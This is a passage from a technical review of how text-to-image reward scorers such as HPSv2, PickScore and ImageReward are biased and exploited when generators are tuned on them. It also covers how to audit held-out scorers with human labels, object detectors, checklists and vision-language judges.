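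In a second comparison, the real photographs were the more attractive set, and they led by only 12 points. The difference in attractiveness was about 10 points instead of 34, so the second comparison isn't an exact reversal of the first. Mannering and colleagues constructed both comparisons deliberately and present them as evidence of a vulnerability, not as an estimate of how distorted real leaderboards are.

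They then looked for the same bias in scorers. They used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time in 100 celebrity photographs. Editing each photograph for 40 attributes, at four random strengths per attribute, gave 16,000 images, which they scored with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly each scorer's output correlated with the size of the attractiveness edit.

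| Scorer | Backbone | Correlation | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | CLIP | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | CLIP | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.30 | 4th |

Plain CLIP and the aesthetic predictor served as controls, and attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates of either score. Since several of the biased scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, Mannering and colleagues infer that the bias appears only with training on human preferences. HPSv3's score also rises with attractiveness even though its backbone isn't CLIP, which supports their inference. But the aesthetic predictor is a poor control because it too learned from human ratings. Its fifth-strongest correlation has a magnitude of 0.31, so its correlation with attractiveness could be about as large as ImageReward's.

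The editing model may also have changed other things along with attractiveness, such as image quality. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two datasets, and found a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in both. This is a better estimate for HPSv3 than 0.52. For images that five current and older generators made from detailed prompts, the correlations for HPSv3, HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. In ordinary use, then, attractiveness explains a small part of the differences between scores. But tuning a generator to raise the score can greatly amplify a small preference.

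Mannering and colleagues show this with ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise of each image to raise a score. They used it to raise the HPSv2.1 score of images generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, average HPSv2.1 rose from 0.284 to 0.348. Attractiveness, as predicted by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the images no longer followed the prompt. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Average predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds in both experiments, one with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and HPSv2.1 and the other with a small face generator and PickScore.

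They didn't report held-out scores for these runs. Judging by the correlations, PickScore, MPS and HPSv3 would probably have risen too, or at least fallen less than they should have for images that ignore the prompt. Human raters might also miss the problem. If they choose the images they like without seeing the prompt, their judgments will contain the same bias that the scorers learned from earlier raters.

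An evaluator can partly correct for an error like this, but only after someone has identified it and can measure it. Mannering and colleagues add a multiple of predicted attractiveness to each score, chosen so that the corrected score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the score's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

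### Scorers that change who is in the picture

A study of race and gender suggests that ImageReward is not the safest held-out scorer for a generator tuned on HPSv2, though the attractiveness results might suggest that it is. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also used ReNO, with three fast generators and several scorers. They first searched for starting noise from which a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor" would produce, for example, an Asian woman. They then optimized that noise for each scorer. To classify the person's apparent race before and after optimization, they compared each image with photographs of people who had stated their own race.

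As a baseline, they optimized for fine detail, a measure that involves no training data. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whom the classifier labelled White after optimization. The last column is the unweighted average of the other three.

| Optimized for | Asian | Black | Latino | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 89 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 76 |
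| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 36 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 21 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 20 |
| Fine detail (baseline) | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 20 |

In the baseline, about a fifth of the people changed category even though the target had nothing to do with race. PickScore changed no more people than that. HPSv2 and ImageReward turned most people White, although the prompts didn't mention race. Yet HPSv2 has the same backbone as PickScore and a different one from ImageReward.

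Different amounts of optimization could explain part of this. Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO's default weights, which are 5.0 for HPSv2, 1.0 for ImageReward and 0.05 for PickScore. PickScore may have had less influence, but the weights alone can't establish this because the scorers have different scales. One result counts against this explanation. In a related experiment with prompts for full-body photographs, PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any scorer.

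The scores also fit the pattern. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of matched images that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". The differences for PickScore and CLIP were smaller but similar in direction. When the prompt named an occupation, the scorers tended to give higher scores to men in jobs with a male majority in US employment statistics, and to women in jobs with a female majority.

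If a generator tuned on HPSv2 starts drawing nearly everyone as White, ImageReward is likely to give the new images higher scores, even though it has a different backbone. PickScore would be the better check for this. For attractiveness, ImageReward is the better check, because PickScore has nearly the same bias as HPSv2.1. PickScore's advantage on race may be limited to ReNO, however. When Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned their face generator on PickScore, non-White faces often became White.

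### What a related scorer can still detect

These studies show that scorers share some errors, but not that tuning will always exploit them. An optimizer can instead exploit a weakness that only the training reward has, which a related scorer will expose. Something like this probably happened when Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on HPSv2. PickScore stalled, even though the two scorers share a backbone.

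A fall in a related scorer's score is still informative because shared overrating can't explain it, though the held-out scorer's own error $V$ can. $V$ probably explains the BrushNet result, where the HPSv2 score fell after training on PickScore's choices but GPT-4's rating rose. HPSv2 tends to score vivid colour higher, which is part of $V$ in that pairing, and the new images were less vivid. A fall on a related scorer is a good reason to look at the images, but it needs support from a person or an unrelated measure before it counts as evidence of harm.

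Data and raters seem to matter more than the backbone for the biases that researchers have measured. HPSv2 and PickScore share a backbone but were trained on different data, and they have opposite colour preferences and very different effects on race. HPSv3 and PickScore have different backbones, but both favour attractive faces, and HPSv3's training mixture includes some of PickScore's data. The backbone may still be responsible for other errors, such as miscounting objects or overlooking a malformed hand, which none of these studies tested.

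Data and rating instructions could also explain ImageReward's weaker preference for attractive faces. Its instructions put less weight on personal taste than those of the other four scorers. When Mannering and colleagues replaced the neutral caption with a detailed description of each image, ImageReward's scores no longer correlated with attractiveness, while the other four scorers' still did. The researchers suggest the instructions as a plausible cause, and their participants showed less bias when asked about fidelity. But ImageReward is also the only one of the five with a BLIP backbone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the backbone.

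### An experiment to separate backbone from data

Researchers could train four scorers with the same loss and the same number of preference pairs, one for each combination of two backbones (CLIP-H and BLIP) and two datasets (Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2). They would then tune a generator on one scorer, score its checkpoints with the other three, and ask people to compare the same checkpoints with the base model.

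The same real improvement raises different scorers' scores by different amounts, so each scorer needs its own unit. A suitable unit is the average amount by which the scorer rates the image people prefer above the other, across pairs of images from the base model. The gains below, for a generator tuned on the scorer with CLIP-H and Pick-a-Pic, are invented to show how to read the result.

| Held-out scorer | What it shares with the training reward | Gain |
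|---|---|---|
| BLIP, HPDv2 | Neither | 0.2 |
| CLIP-H, HPDv2 | Backbone | 0.3 |
| BLIP, Pick-a-Pic | Data | 0.6 |

Here, sharing the backbone adds 0.1 to the apparent gain and sharing the data adds 0.4, so shared data would be the more serious problem. The researchers would need to repeat the tuning with each of the four scorers as the training reward, because one scorer might be easier to exploit than the others. Training each scorer from several random seeds would show how much the gains vary by chance.

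The human comparisons are necessary because some of the extra 0.4 could be real improvement. Two scorers trained on Pick-a-Pic have learned the same users' tastes, and a generator that satisfies those tastes is better by those users' standards. If people from outside both datasets also find a gain of about 0.2, the rest is either shared error or a preference specific to Pick-a-Pic's users.

Ma and colleagues have already trained part of such a grid by training the HPSv3 architecture on three older datasets, but they measured only the scorers' accuracy on existing images. They didn't tune generators on these scorers, so their results can't show which errors an optimizer would exploit.

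The grid would still not separate the effects of the images from those of the raters, since each dataset has its own images and raters. Separating them would require two groups of people to label the same image pairs, one instructed to judge fidelity and the other aesthetics. Scorers trained on the two sets of labels would differ only in what their raters were asked to judge. If tuning a generator on the aesthetic scorer raised its fidelity score much less than its aesthetic score, changing the instructions would be a way to get a more independent held-out scorer without new images or a new backbone.

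## Auditing a held-out scorer before trusting it

An evaluator who has to use existing scorers can still check how well each one scores images from the generator being tested. Published preference accuracy can't replace this check, because tuning pushes the generator toward images that the training reward scores highly, and these differ from the images in the test sets. For example, DiT-Reward was the most accurate scorer on HPDv3 in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but when they tuned a generator on it, faces still became frontal and rigid, and invented details accumulated.

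### How tuning makes a rare mistake common

Suppose that 2 percent of the base model's images contain a flaw, such as garbled lettering, that raises the training reward by two points. The held-out scorer agrees with people on only 20 percent of pairs in which exactly one image has the flaw, but on 75 percent of all other pairs. Only about 4 percent of pairs from the base model contain exactly one flawed image, so the scorer's overall accuracy on base-model pairs drops only to 73 percent, and the problem is easy to miss.

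Suppose tuning reweights the base model's images by $e^{\lambda s}$, as in the model of shared errors, with $\lambda=2$. If the flaw is unrelated to everything else that affects the training reward, the odds of an image having it rise by a factor of $e^{2\times 2}$, or about 55, and 53 percent of the tuned images have it. Although the scorer hasn't changed, its accuracy at comparing a tuned image with a base image is now 46 percent, which is worse than guessing.

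An audit needs human choices on two groups of pairs. Ordinary pairs contain two base-model images for the same prompt. Tail pairs contain a tuned image from the top tenth by training reward and the base model's image for the same prompt and seed. The evaluator should choose the tail by training reward rather than held-out score, because the audit is meant to test the held-out scorer where the optimizer has pushed hardest. Some pairs are harder to judge than others, so the evaluator should compare the two groups using pairs with similar rater agreement.

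Accuracy alone can hide the kind of error that matters most. These invented results are for 200 tail pairs:

| | People prefer the tuned image | People prefer the base image |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer prefers the tuned image | 75 | 55 |
| Scorer prefers the base image | 15 | 55 |

The scorer agrees with people on 130 pairs, or 65 percent, which could easily match its accuracy on ordinary pairs. But people prefer the tuned image in 45 percent of pairs, while the scorer rates it higher in 65 percent, so the scorer wrongly shows the tuned generator winning. Random mistakes would split the 70 disagreements about evenly, but the scorer rates the tuned image higher in 55 of them and lower in 15, which is more than four standard errors from an even split. A less accurate scorer with evenly split mistakes would be a better check on this generator.

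### TIA2, an early audit of ImageReward and PickScore

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2 to test how well scorers judge whether an image matches its prompt. It has 550 prompts: 100 general ones from existing collections, 150 that ask for one to six of an object, and 300 that combine two objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 images for each prompt, 27,500 in all. Three annotators marked each image good or bad, or skipped it. An image counted as good if at least two annotators marked it good, and only 42 percent of the images met this standard.

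Kim and colleagues evaluated each scorer on each prompt's 50 images separately, then averaged the results over prompts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision at 5 (AP@5) depends only on the five highest-scoring images and is higher when the good ones come first. Spearman's correlation compares the scorer's ranking with the average of the three labels.

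| Prompts | Scorer | AUROC | AP@5 | AP@25 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.708 | 0.361 |
| General | PickScore | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.706 | 0.325 |
| Counting | ImageReward | 0.657 | 0.611 | 0.570 | 0.208 |
| Counting | PickScore | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.650 | 0.340 |
| Two objects | ImageReward | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.699 | 0.538 |
| Two objects | PickScore | 0.785 | 0.848 | 0.741 | 0.521 |

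On general prompts, ImageReward is slightly better over the whole ranking, but PickScore is slightly better at the top, which is the better guide to how a scorer will behave when used to select images. Neither difference is reported with a confidence interval. On counting prompts, PickScore is clearly better by every measure.

The counting average also obscures how much worse both scorers get as the requested number rises. In Kim and colleagues' per-prompt results, averaged over the 25 kinds of object, ImageReward's AUROC falls from 0.84 when the prompt asks for two objects to 0.51 when it asks for six, and PickScore's falls from 0.87 to 0.59. ImageReward is therefore close to chance at six. An evaluator who held it out while tuning a generator to count could tell almost nothing from its score about whether the generator had learned to draw six objects.

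TIA2 is seriously limited as an audit of held-out scorers because every image comes from an untuned generator. If scores are Gaussian, the five best of 50 images average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so AP@5 tests a scorer on images about as far above the mean as best-of-16 would select. Reward fine-tuning can push scores much higher and produce images that never appeared among the 50.

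Kim and colleagues did go on to tune Stable Diffusion 2.1, and asked people about the results. They wanted to test TextNorm, their correction for a scorer's lack of confidence. It scores an image with its real prompt $x_0$ and with several similar but wrong prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, such as "three dogs" for "two dogs", and then computes

$$r^X(x_0,y)=\frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m}e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}.$$

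Here $y$ is the image, $r$ is the original scorer and $\tau$ is a scale. An image that scores about as well with the wrong prompts as with the right one gets a low result. TextNorm combined ImageReward and PickScore in this way and reached an AUROC of 0.807 on counting prompts.

The human evaluation used one generator tuned on each reward with 30 of the benchmark's prompts. Three annotators compared 60 sets of four images. With supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring images, the TextNorm generator won on prompt matching about twice as often as the ImageReward and PickScore generators, with similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, it won on prompt matching by a larger margin, but its images were of lower quality.

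This is some, though not strong, evidence that a scorer that does better in an audit is safer to optimize, because Kim and colleagues had adjusted TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark that supplied the prompts. They also compared the generators tuned on ImageReward and PickScore only with the one tuned on TextNorm, so the study doesn't show whether people preferred either of them to the untuned model. The loss of quality under reinforcement learning is the more useful result. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because TIA2's annotators had mainly judged whether the image matched the prompt. If so, passing an audit of prompt matching doesn't show how a scorer handles ugly images.

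### Malformed objects

Hong and colleagues' Janus-Pro generators produced malformed objects under every training reward, so they tested whether scorers could detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible structural fault, such as a distorted object or an extra limb. A scorer got one point for rating the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise.

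| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor probably did worse, which means a generator could raise its aesthetic score while drawing more deformed objects.

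ImageReward and UnifiedReward have nearly the same accuracy but fail in very different ways. When UnifiedReward gave the two images different scores, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for ImageReward. But it gave both images the same score in almost half the pairs. As a held-out scorer, UnifiedReward would therefore seldom move in the wrong direction on such faults, but its score might not change when they became common. Counting ties as failures would cut its accuracy to 43 percent, so an audit has to state how it counts ties and should report them separately.

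The two images in each pair share a prompt but can differ in more than the fault. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 scored the faulty image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227. ORM, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, also scored the faulty image higher, so that image may have followed the prompt better. Some of the mistakes in the table could be reasonable trade-offs between a fault and a better match.

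Hong and colleagues also built their own scorer, ArtifactReward, by automatically refining the question they asked a vision-language model. It reached 0.80 on these pairs. That figure may overstate how well the scorer works in general, because they refined the question on a dataset of similar size and kind.

### Typical but wrong

Scorers can also prefer an image that looks good but doesn't match the prompt. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested this in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* with a benchmark called PROTOBIAS. Each prompt uses a broad word such as "animal" and adds one detail that a person can easily check. In one example, the prompt specifies an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, which is a more typical animal, but gets the branch detail wrong.

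The benchmark has 45,400 such pairs in three groups of images: animals, objects and people. The people group uses social stereotypes in place of typical members of a category. Two vision-language models checked that each image showed the intended content, and automatic measures found almost no difference in technical quality between the correct and wrong images. Six annotators then judged 900 pairs. Ties count as failures in the results for those pairs.

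| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| VQAScore | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PickScore | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CLIPScore | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

PickScore and HPSv2 get far fewer than 50 percent of the pairs right in all three groups. A scorer that overlooked the branches would get about half right, so these two are probably biased towards the wrong image because it looks more typical. A bias towards typical images would be dangerous in a held-out scorer if tuning makes a generator's images more generic, as it often seems to. PickScore and HPSv2 might then reward the generator for replacing the unusual animal with a cat.

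High accuracy on PROTOBIAS is harder to interpret than low accuracy. The less typical subject is correct in every pair, so a scorer could do well by always choosing it, without checking whether the image matches the prompt. Roy and colleagues trained their own scorer, ProtoScore, on 12,000 pairs from the benchmark. Its accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.98 in the three groups, higher than the human majority's, but its agreement with people's choices was weak (a kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). ProtoScore may have learned to favor the less typical subject. An audit that uses this design should also include pairs in which the typical subject is correct.

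An easier way to test whether a scorer can read details is to keep the image and change the prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs one image with a correct and an incorrect description and counts how often a scorer rates the correct one higher. Because both scores are for the same image, its beauty or faults cannot favour either description. The images and descriptions came from existing benchmarks, so the test needed no new human labels.

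| Scorer | Position of objects (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Count) | Who does what to whom (Winoground) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 52.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| PickScore | 50.6 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| HPSv2 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| HPSv3 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

All figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50. The three older scorers can't tell whether one object is to the left of another, although all of them score above 60 on ImageReward's preference data. HPSv3 is much better at judging left from right, but still weak at counting.

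Su and colleagues blame preference training for the remaining weakness, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as HPSv3's base model, scored 97.0 percent on positions and 83.4 on Winoground. HPSv3 is built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of that gap may come from differences between the two Qwen models. But when Su and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model on ImageReward's data, its visual understanding also declined. Their explanation is therefore probably right, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

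### Older scorers and richer images

The failures so far would make a bad generator look good. An older scorer can also make a good one look bad. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP penalize an image for containing more than its prompt mentions. They approximate a CLIP score as

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}},$$

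where $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v;t)$ is what the image and prompt share, and $I(v|t)$ is everything else in the image. If the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shares all 4, raising the extra detail from 5 units to 12 lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.50. CLIP doesn't literally calculate these quantities, so the formula is an analogy and the argument depends on the measurements.

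Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts and had a language model add detail to each. Six generators made images from both versions, and scorers rated the images. The table shows the average score for the short prompts, then for the detailed ones.

| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
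| SDXL | 21.85 → 21.79 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 21.95 → 21.85 | 1.038 → 0.955 | 6.40 → 6.70 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.02 → 21.90 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

Scores from PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 fell for all six generators, while scores from the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, rose. So if tuning teaches a generator to add attractive detail, its held-out preference scores could fall slightly even if it has not exploited its training reward.

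That result is narrower than a general bias against strong generators, since newer generators still score higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore. Ba and colleagues also assumed that the richer images were better without asking people to confirm it. Someone who asked for a plain picture might prefer the images that scored higher on PickScore.

The size of this bias helps in interpreting score drops in other studies. For the five newer generators, added detail lowered PickScore by 0.02 to 0.12 points and ImageReward by less than 0.09. When He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly, PickScore fell by 0.58 and ImageReward by 0.22, too much for this bias alone to explain. But the PickScore drops of 0.03 to 0.07 that Kim and Sim found with Stable Diffusion 3 are small enough that more detailed images could explain them.

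Ba and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on new scorers designed not to penalize extra detail, and ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts. They preferred images from the best tuned version over those from the untuned model 71 percent of the time. That version's PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores also rose, so the older scores did track a real improvement in this case.

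The held-out scorers did worse at comparing two tuned generators. Annotators preferred two of the new generators to one tuned on PickScore, 62 and 71 percent of the time respectively. But ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, neither of which was used to tune any of the three, scored the PickScore generator highest. The scores and the human choices come from different prompts, so the comparison isn't clean, but an audit on tuned images could catch this kind of reversal.

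If a scorer's scores for different images move closer together during tuning, the scorer may be outdated, but confirming this requires human labels on the tuned images. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning, and treats this as a loss of ability to tell images apart. The images were also becoming more alike, though, which would shrink an accurate scorer's spread too. The standard deviation for the paper's own scorer rose from 1.23 to 2.67, but that scorer's training directly encourages a larger spread.

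### An audit that most evaluators can afford

A useful minimum is 400 pairs of images, 200 ordinary and 200 from the tail, each pair from a different prompt. With three raters per pair and 15 seconds per judgement, this takes about five hours of rating time. The same labels can test every candidate scorer, so adding another requires only the computing time to run it.

1. Before looking at any scores, decide how to count ties and what result would rule out a scorer.
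2. Collect the human choices, without showing raters which image came from the tuned generator.
3. For each scorer, compare accuracy on the two groups. At around 70 percent accuracy, the difference has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a fall of less than 9 points could be chance.
4. In the tail pairs, count how many mistakes favour the tuned image and how many favour the base image.
5. Run Su and colleagues' test on whatever details matter for the generator, such as counts or positions.
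6. Look at the tail pairs where the scorer and the raters disagreed, and group them by what went wrong.

The last step needs no statistics and may be the most informative. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an audit of 205 failures from a tuned checkpoint that found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, in one case on a napkin, and it made cinematic photographs when the prompt had specified another style. Once an evaluator has found such a pattern, a few dozen pairs of clean and faulty images, as in Hong and colleagues' test, are enough to show whether a scorer badly fails to detect it.

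The audit's results determine how to use each scorer. If a scorer's mistakes in the tail favour tuned images, a rise in its score is weak evidence of improvement, but a fall is still a warning. If the mistakes favour base images, as they might with an older scorer and a generator that adds detail, a rise is informative but a small fall isn't. The audit applies only to one generator and one training reward, since another reward would lead to different exploits. The 200 tail pairs also show directly whether people like the images that the training reward favours most, but they can't fairly estimate the generator's overall win rate because they come only from the top tenth of its images.

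## Held-out measures of a different kind

An audit may show that no preference scorer handles a particular generator's images well. Even a scorer that passes has learned from people's choices between images, as the training reward usually has. Other measures rely less on this kind of data. An object detector or a checklist can test whether an image contains what the prompt describes. A vision-language judge, a general multimodal language model that rates or compares images, can assess the image as a whole, but with less certainty than the narrower checks.

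### Object detectors

GenEval builds prompts like "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster" from templates. An object detector finds the objects in the image, and a program compares their kinds, number and positions with the prompt. An image passes only if it meets every requirement, and the generator's score is the share of its images that pass.

GenEval's score uses no preference data, so making pictures brighter or faces more attractive doesn't raise it. GenEval also tests the positions of objects, which PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward judged no better than chance in Su and colleagues' experiment. It does share one component with the preference scorers, a CLIP model, which it uses to identify the colours of objects.

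The detector measures almost nothing else. In Hong and colleagues' audit, Grounding DINO usually gave a malformed image the same score as a clean one. A steady GenEval score therefore shows only that the right objects are still in the image.

### Checklists

A checklist extends the idea to prompts that no template covers. Ban and colleagues have Gemini 3 Pro break each prompt into yes/no questions and record which questions depend on others. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the questions are whether there is a cat, whether it is red, whether there is a chair, whether the chair is blue, and whether the cat is sitting on it. A vision-language model then answers them by looking at the image. The score is

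$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}y_q,\qquad y_q=a_q\prod_{p\in\mathrm{Pa}(q)}y_p,$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $a_q$ is 1 if the model answers yes to question $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{Pa}(q)$ contains the questions that $q$ depends on. Suppose the image shows a red dog on a blue chair. The cat question fails, so the questions about the cat's colour and position fail too, and the score is 2/5. Without the dependencies, a lenient model might accept the dog as the red thing on the chair and give 4/5.

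The prompts must be hard enough that scores don't cluster near the maximum. Ban and colleagues took 310 long prompts from users of Arena, a public site where people compare generators' images, and derived about 31 questions from each prompt. Eleven commercial generators scored between 0.52 and 0.86 on this set, but between 0.89 and 0.97 on an older one, DPG-Bench.

Small questions are also easier to check against people. One annotator answered 1,810 of them for images from an untuned generator. Gemini 3 Flash matched the annotator's answers 93.0 percent of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9 percent, though always answering yes would have matched about 72 percent of the time. A checklist can still miss many failures, because when the correct answer was no, these two models answered yes in 15 to 19 percent of cases, and an older model, Qwen3-VL-32B, did so in about half.

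Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several preference scorers, then measured its checklist score on the 310 hard prompts and its win rate against the untuned model. For the win rate, Gemini 3 Flash compared images for 1,000 ordinary Arena prompts.

| Training reward | Checklist score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.328 | |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 52.2% |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 32.8% |
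| Four scorers combined | 0.322 | 38.2% |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 32.9% |

Tuning on HPSv3 lowered the checklist score, so the generator was leaving out more of what the prompts requested. Tuning on ImageReward barely changed the score, yet the judge preferred the untuned images two times in three. The ImageReward generator apparently kept the requested content but damaged something else that only the judge's broader comparison could detect. Combining PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward didn't prevent the damage either. Ban and colleagues attribute this to an aesthetic bias that all four share, which fits the earlier argument that correlated scorers add little independent evidence.

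The damage also depends on the generator. With FLUX.1-dev, tuning on HPSv3 raised the checklist score from 0.446 to 0.468, and the judge's verdicts were evenly split.

The model that answers a checklist can be related to the preference scorers. During tuning, Ban and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to answer the questions, and the version of UnifiedReward they tested is built on the same model. HPSv3 uses an older Qwen model. An evaluator who tunes on either scorer should have a model from another family answer the checklist.

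### GPT-5 and Gemini as judges during training

Yang and colleagues used vision-language judges to evaluate images throughout tuning. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large twice with the same settings, once on DiT-Reward and once on HPSv3. Every 60 steps they generated images for 2,048 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every image separately. The judges scored prompt alignment, visual quality, realism and richness of detail from 1 to 10, then gave their own overall score.

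In the DiT-Reward run, the training reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after both judges' overall marks had peaked. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern using a synthetic gold reward instead of outside judges. Yang and colleagues saw obvious exploits in the images from both runs at around step 1,020.

The table gives the judges' overall marks, averaged for the tuned generators over 18 checkpoints from step 60 to step 1,080.

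| Judge | Untuned | Tuned on HPSv3 | Tuned on DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

Both judges rated the DiT-Reward generator higher at every checkpoint. On average, GPT-5 rated the HPSv3 run below the untuned model, while Gemini rated it above. Sixteen of the 18 checkpoints come before step 1,020, so these averages mostly cover the period before the worst exploits appeared.

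The separate marks show a trade-off that the overall mark doesn't. The DiT-Reward generator led by 0.4 to 0.7 points on quality, realism and detail. On prompt alignment, the two generators were level early in training, but the DiT-Reward one later fell behind. Its images also tended to have muted colours and stray faces, while the HPSv3 generator's images became too saturated and too high in contrast. The two scorers learned from the same mixture of preference data, so these differences are some evidence that the backbone affects which errors tuning exploits.

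GPT-5 and Gemini aren't known to be derived from either scorer. However, their developers don't publish all their training data, so an evaluator can't rule out that the judges and the scorers share training images or preferences. Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the tuned images, so the accuracy of the curves depends on how well the two models judge images.

### How well judges agree with people

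In an older comparison, judges had at best a narrow lead over trained scorers. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open generators on a five-point scale. They measured how well the judges and scorers matched the researchers' overall ratings. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the second column shows the ordinary correlation.

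| Judge or scorer | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.176 | 0.461 |
| PickScore | 0.164 | 0.498 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.140 | 0.407 |
| HPSv2 | 0.133 | 0.398 |
| ImageReward | 0.128 | 0.398 |
| VQAScore | 0.110 | 0.356 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.071 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.063 | 0.286 |
| Pixtral | 0.045 | 0.140 |

GPT-4o leads on kappa, but PickScore leads on correlation. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all beat the three weakest general models on both measures. All the kappas are low, partly because only one person rated each pair and people judge images differently. The general models date from 2024, so the ranking shouldn't be applied to newer models such as GPT-5.

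Two other results suggest checks for newer judges. GPT-4o and Claude agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present, the quality least related to people's overall preference. A judge may therefore give too much weight to what it can easily verify. Parthasarathy and colleagues also gave the models rendered images of human bodies, half with impossible joint angles. GPT-4o was right 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.2 percent for a person. The models often marked ordinary athletic poses, such as kicking a ball, as impossible.

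Newer judges still miss many errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) introduced FOCUS, a benchmark that covers image generation and written answers about images. For image generation, they generated good images for 750 prompts and had an image-editing model add an error, such as a misspelled shop sign or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked every edit and rejected the overly obvious ones. The judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, each at its highest reasoning setting.

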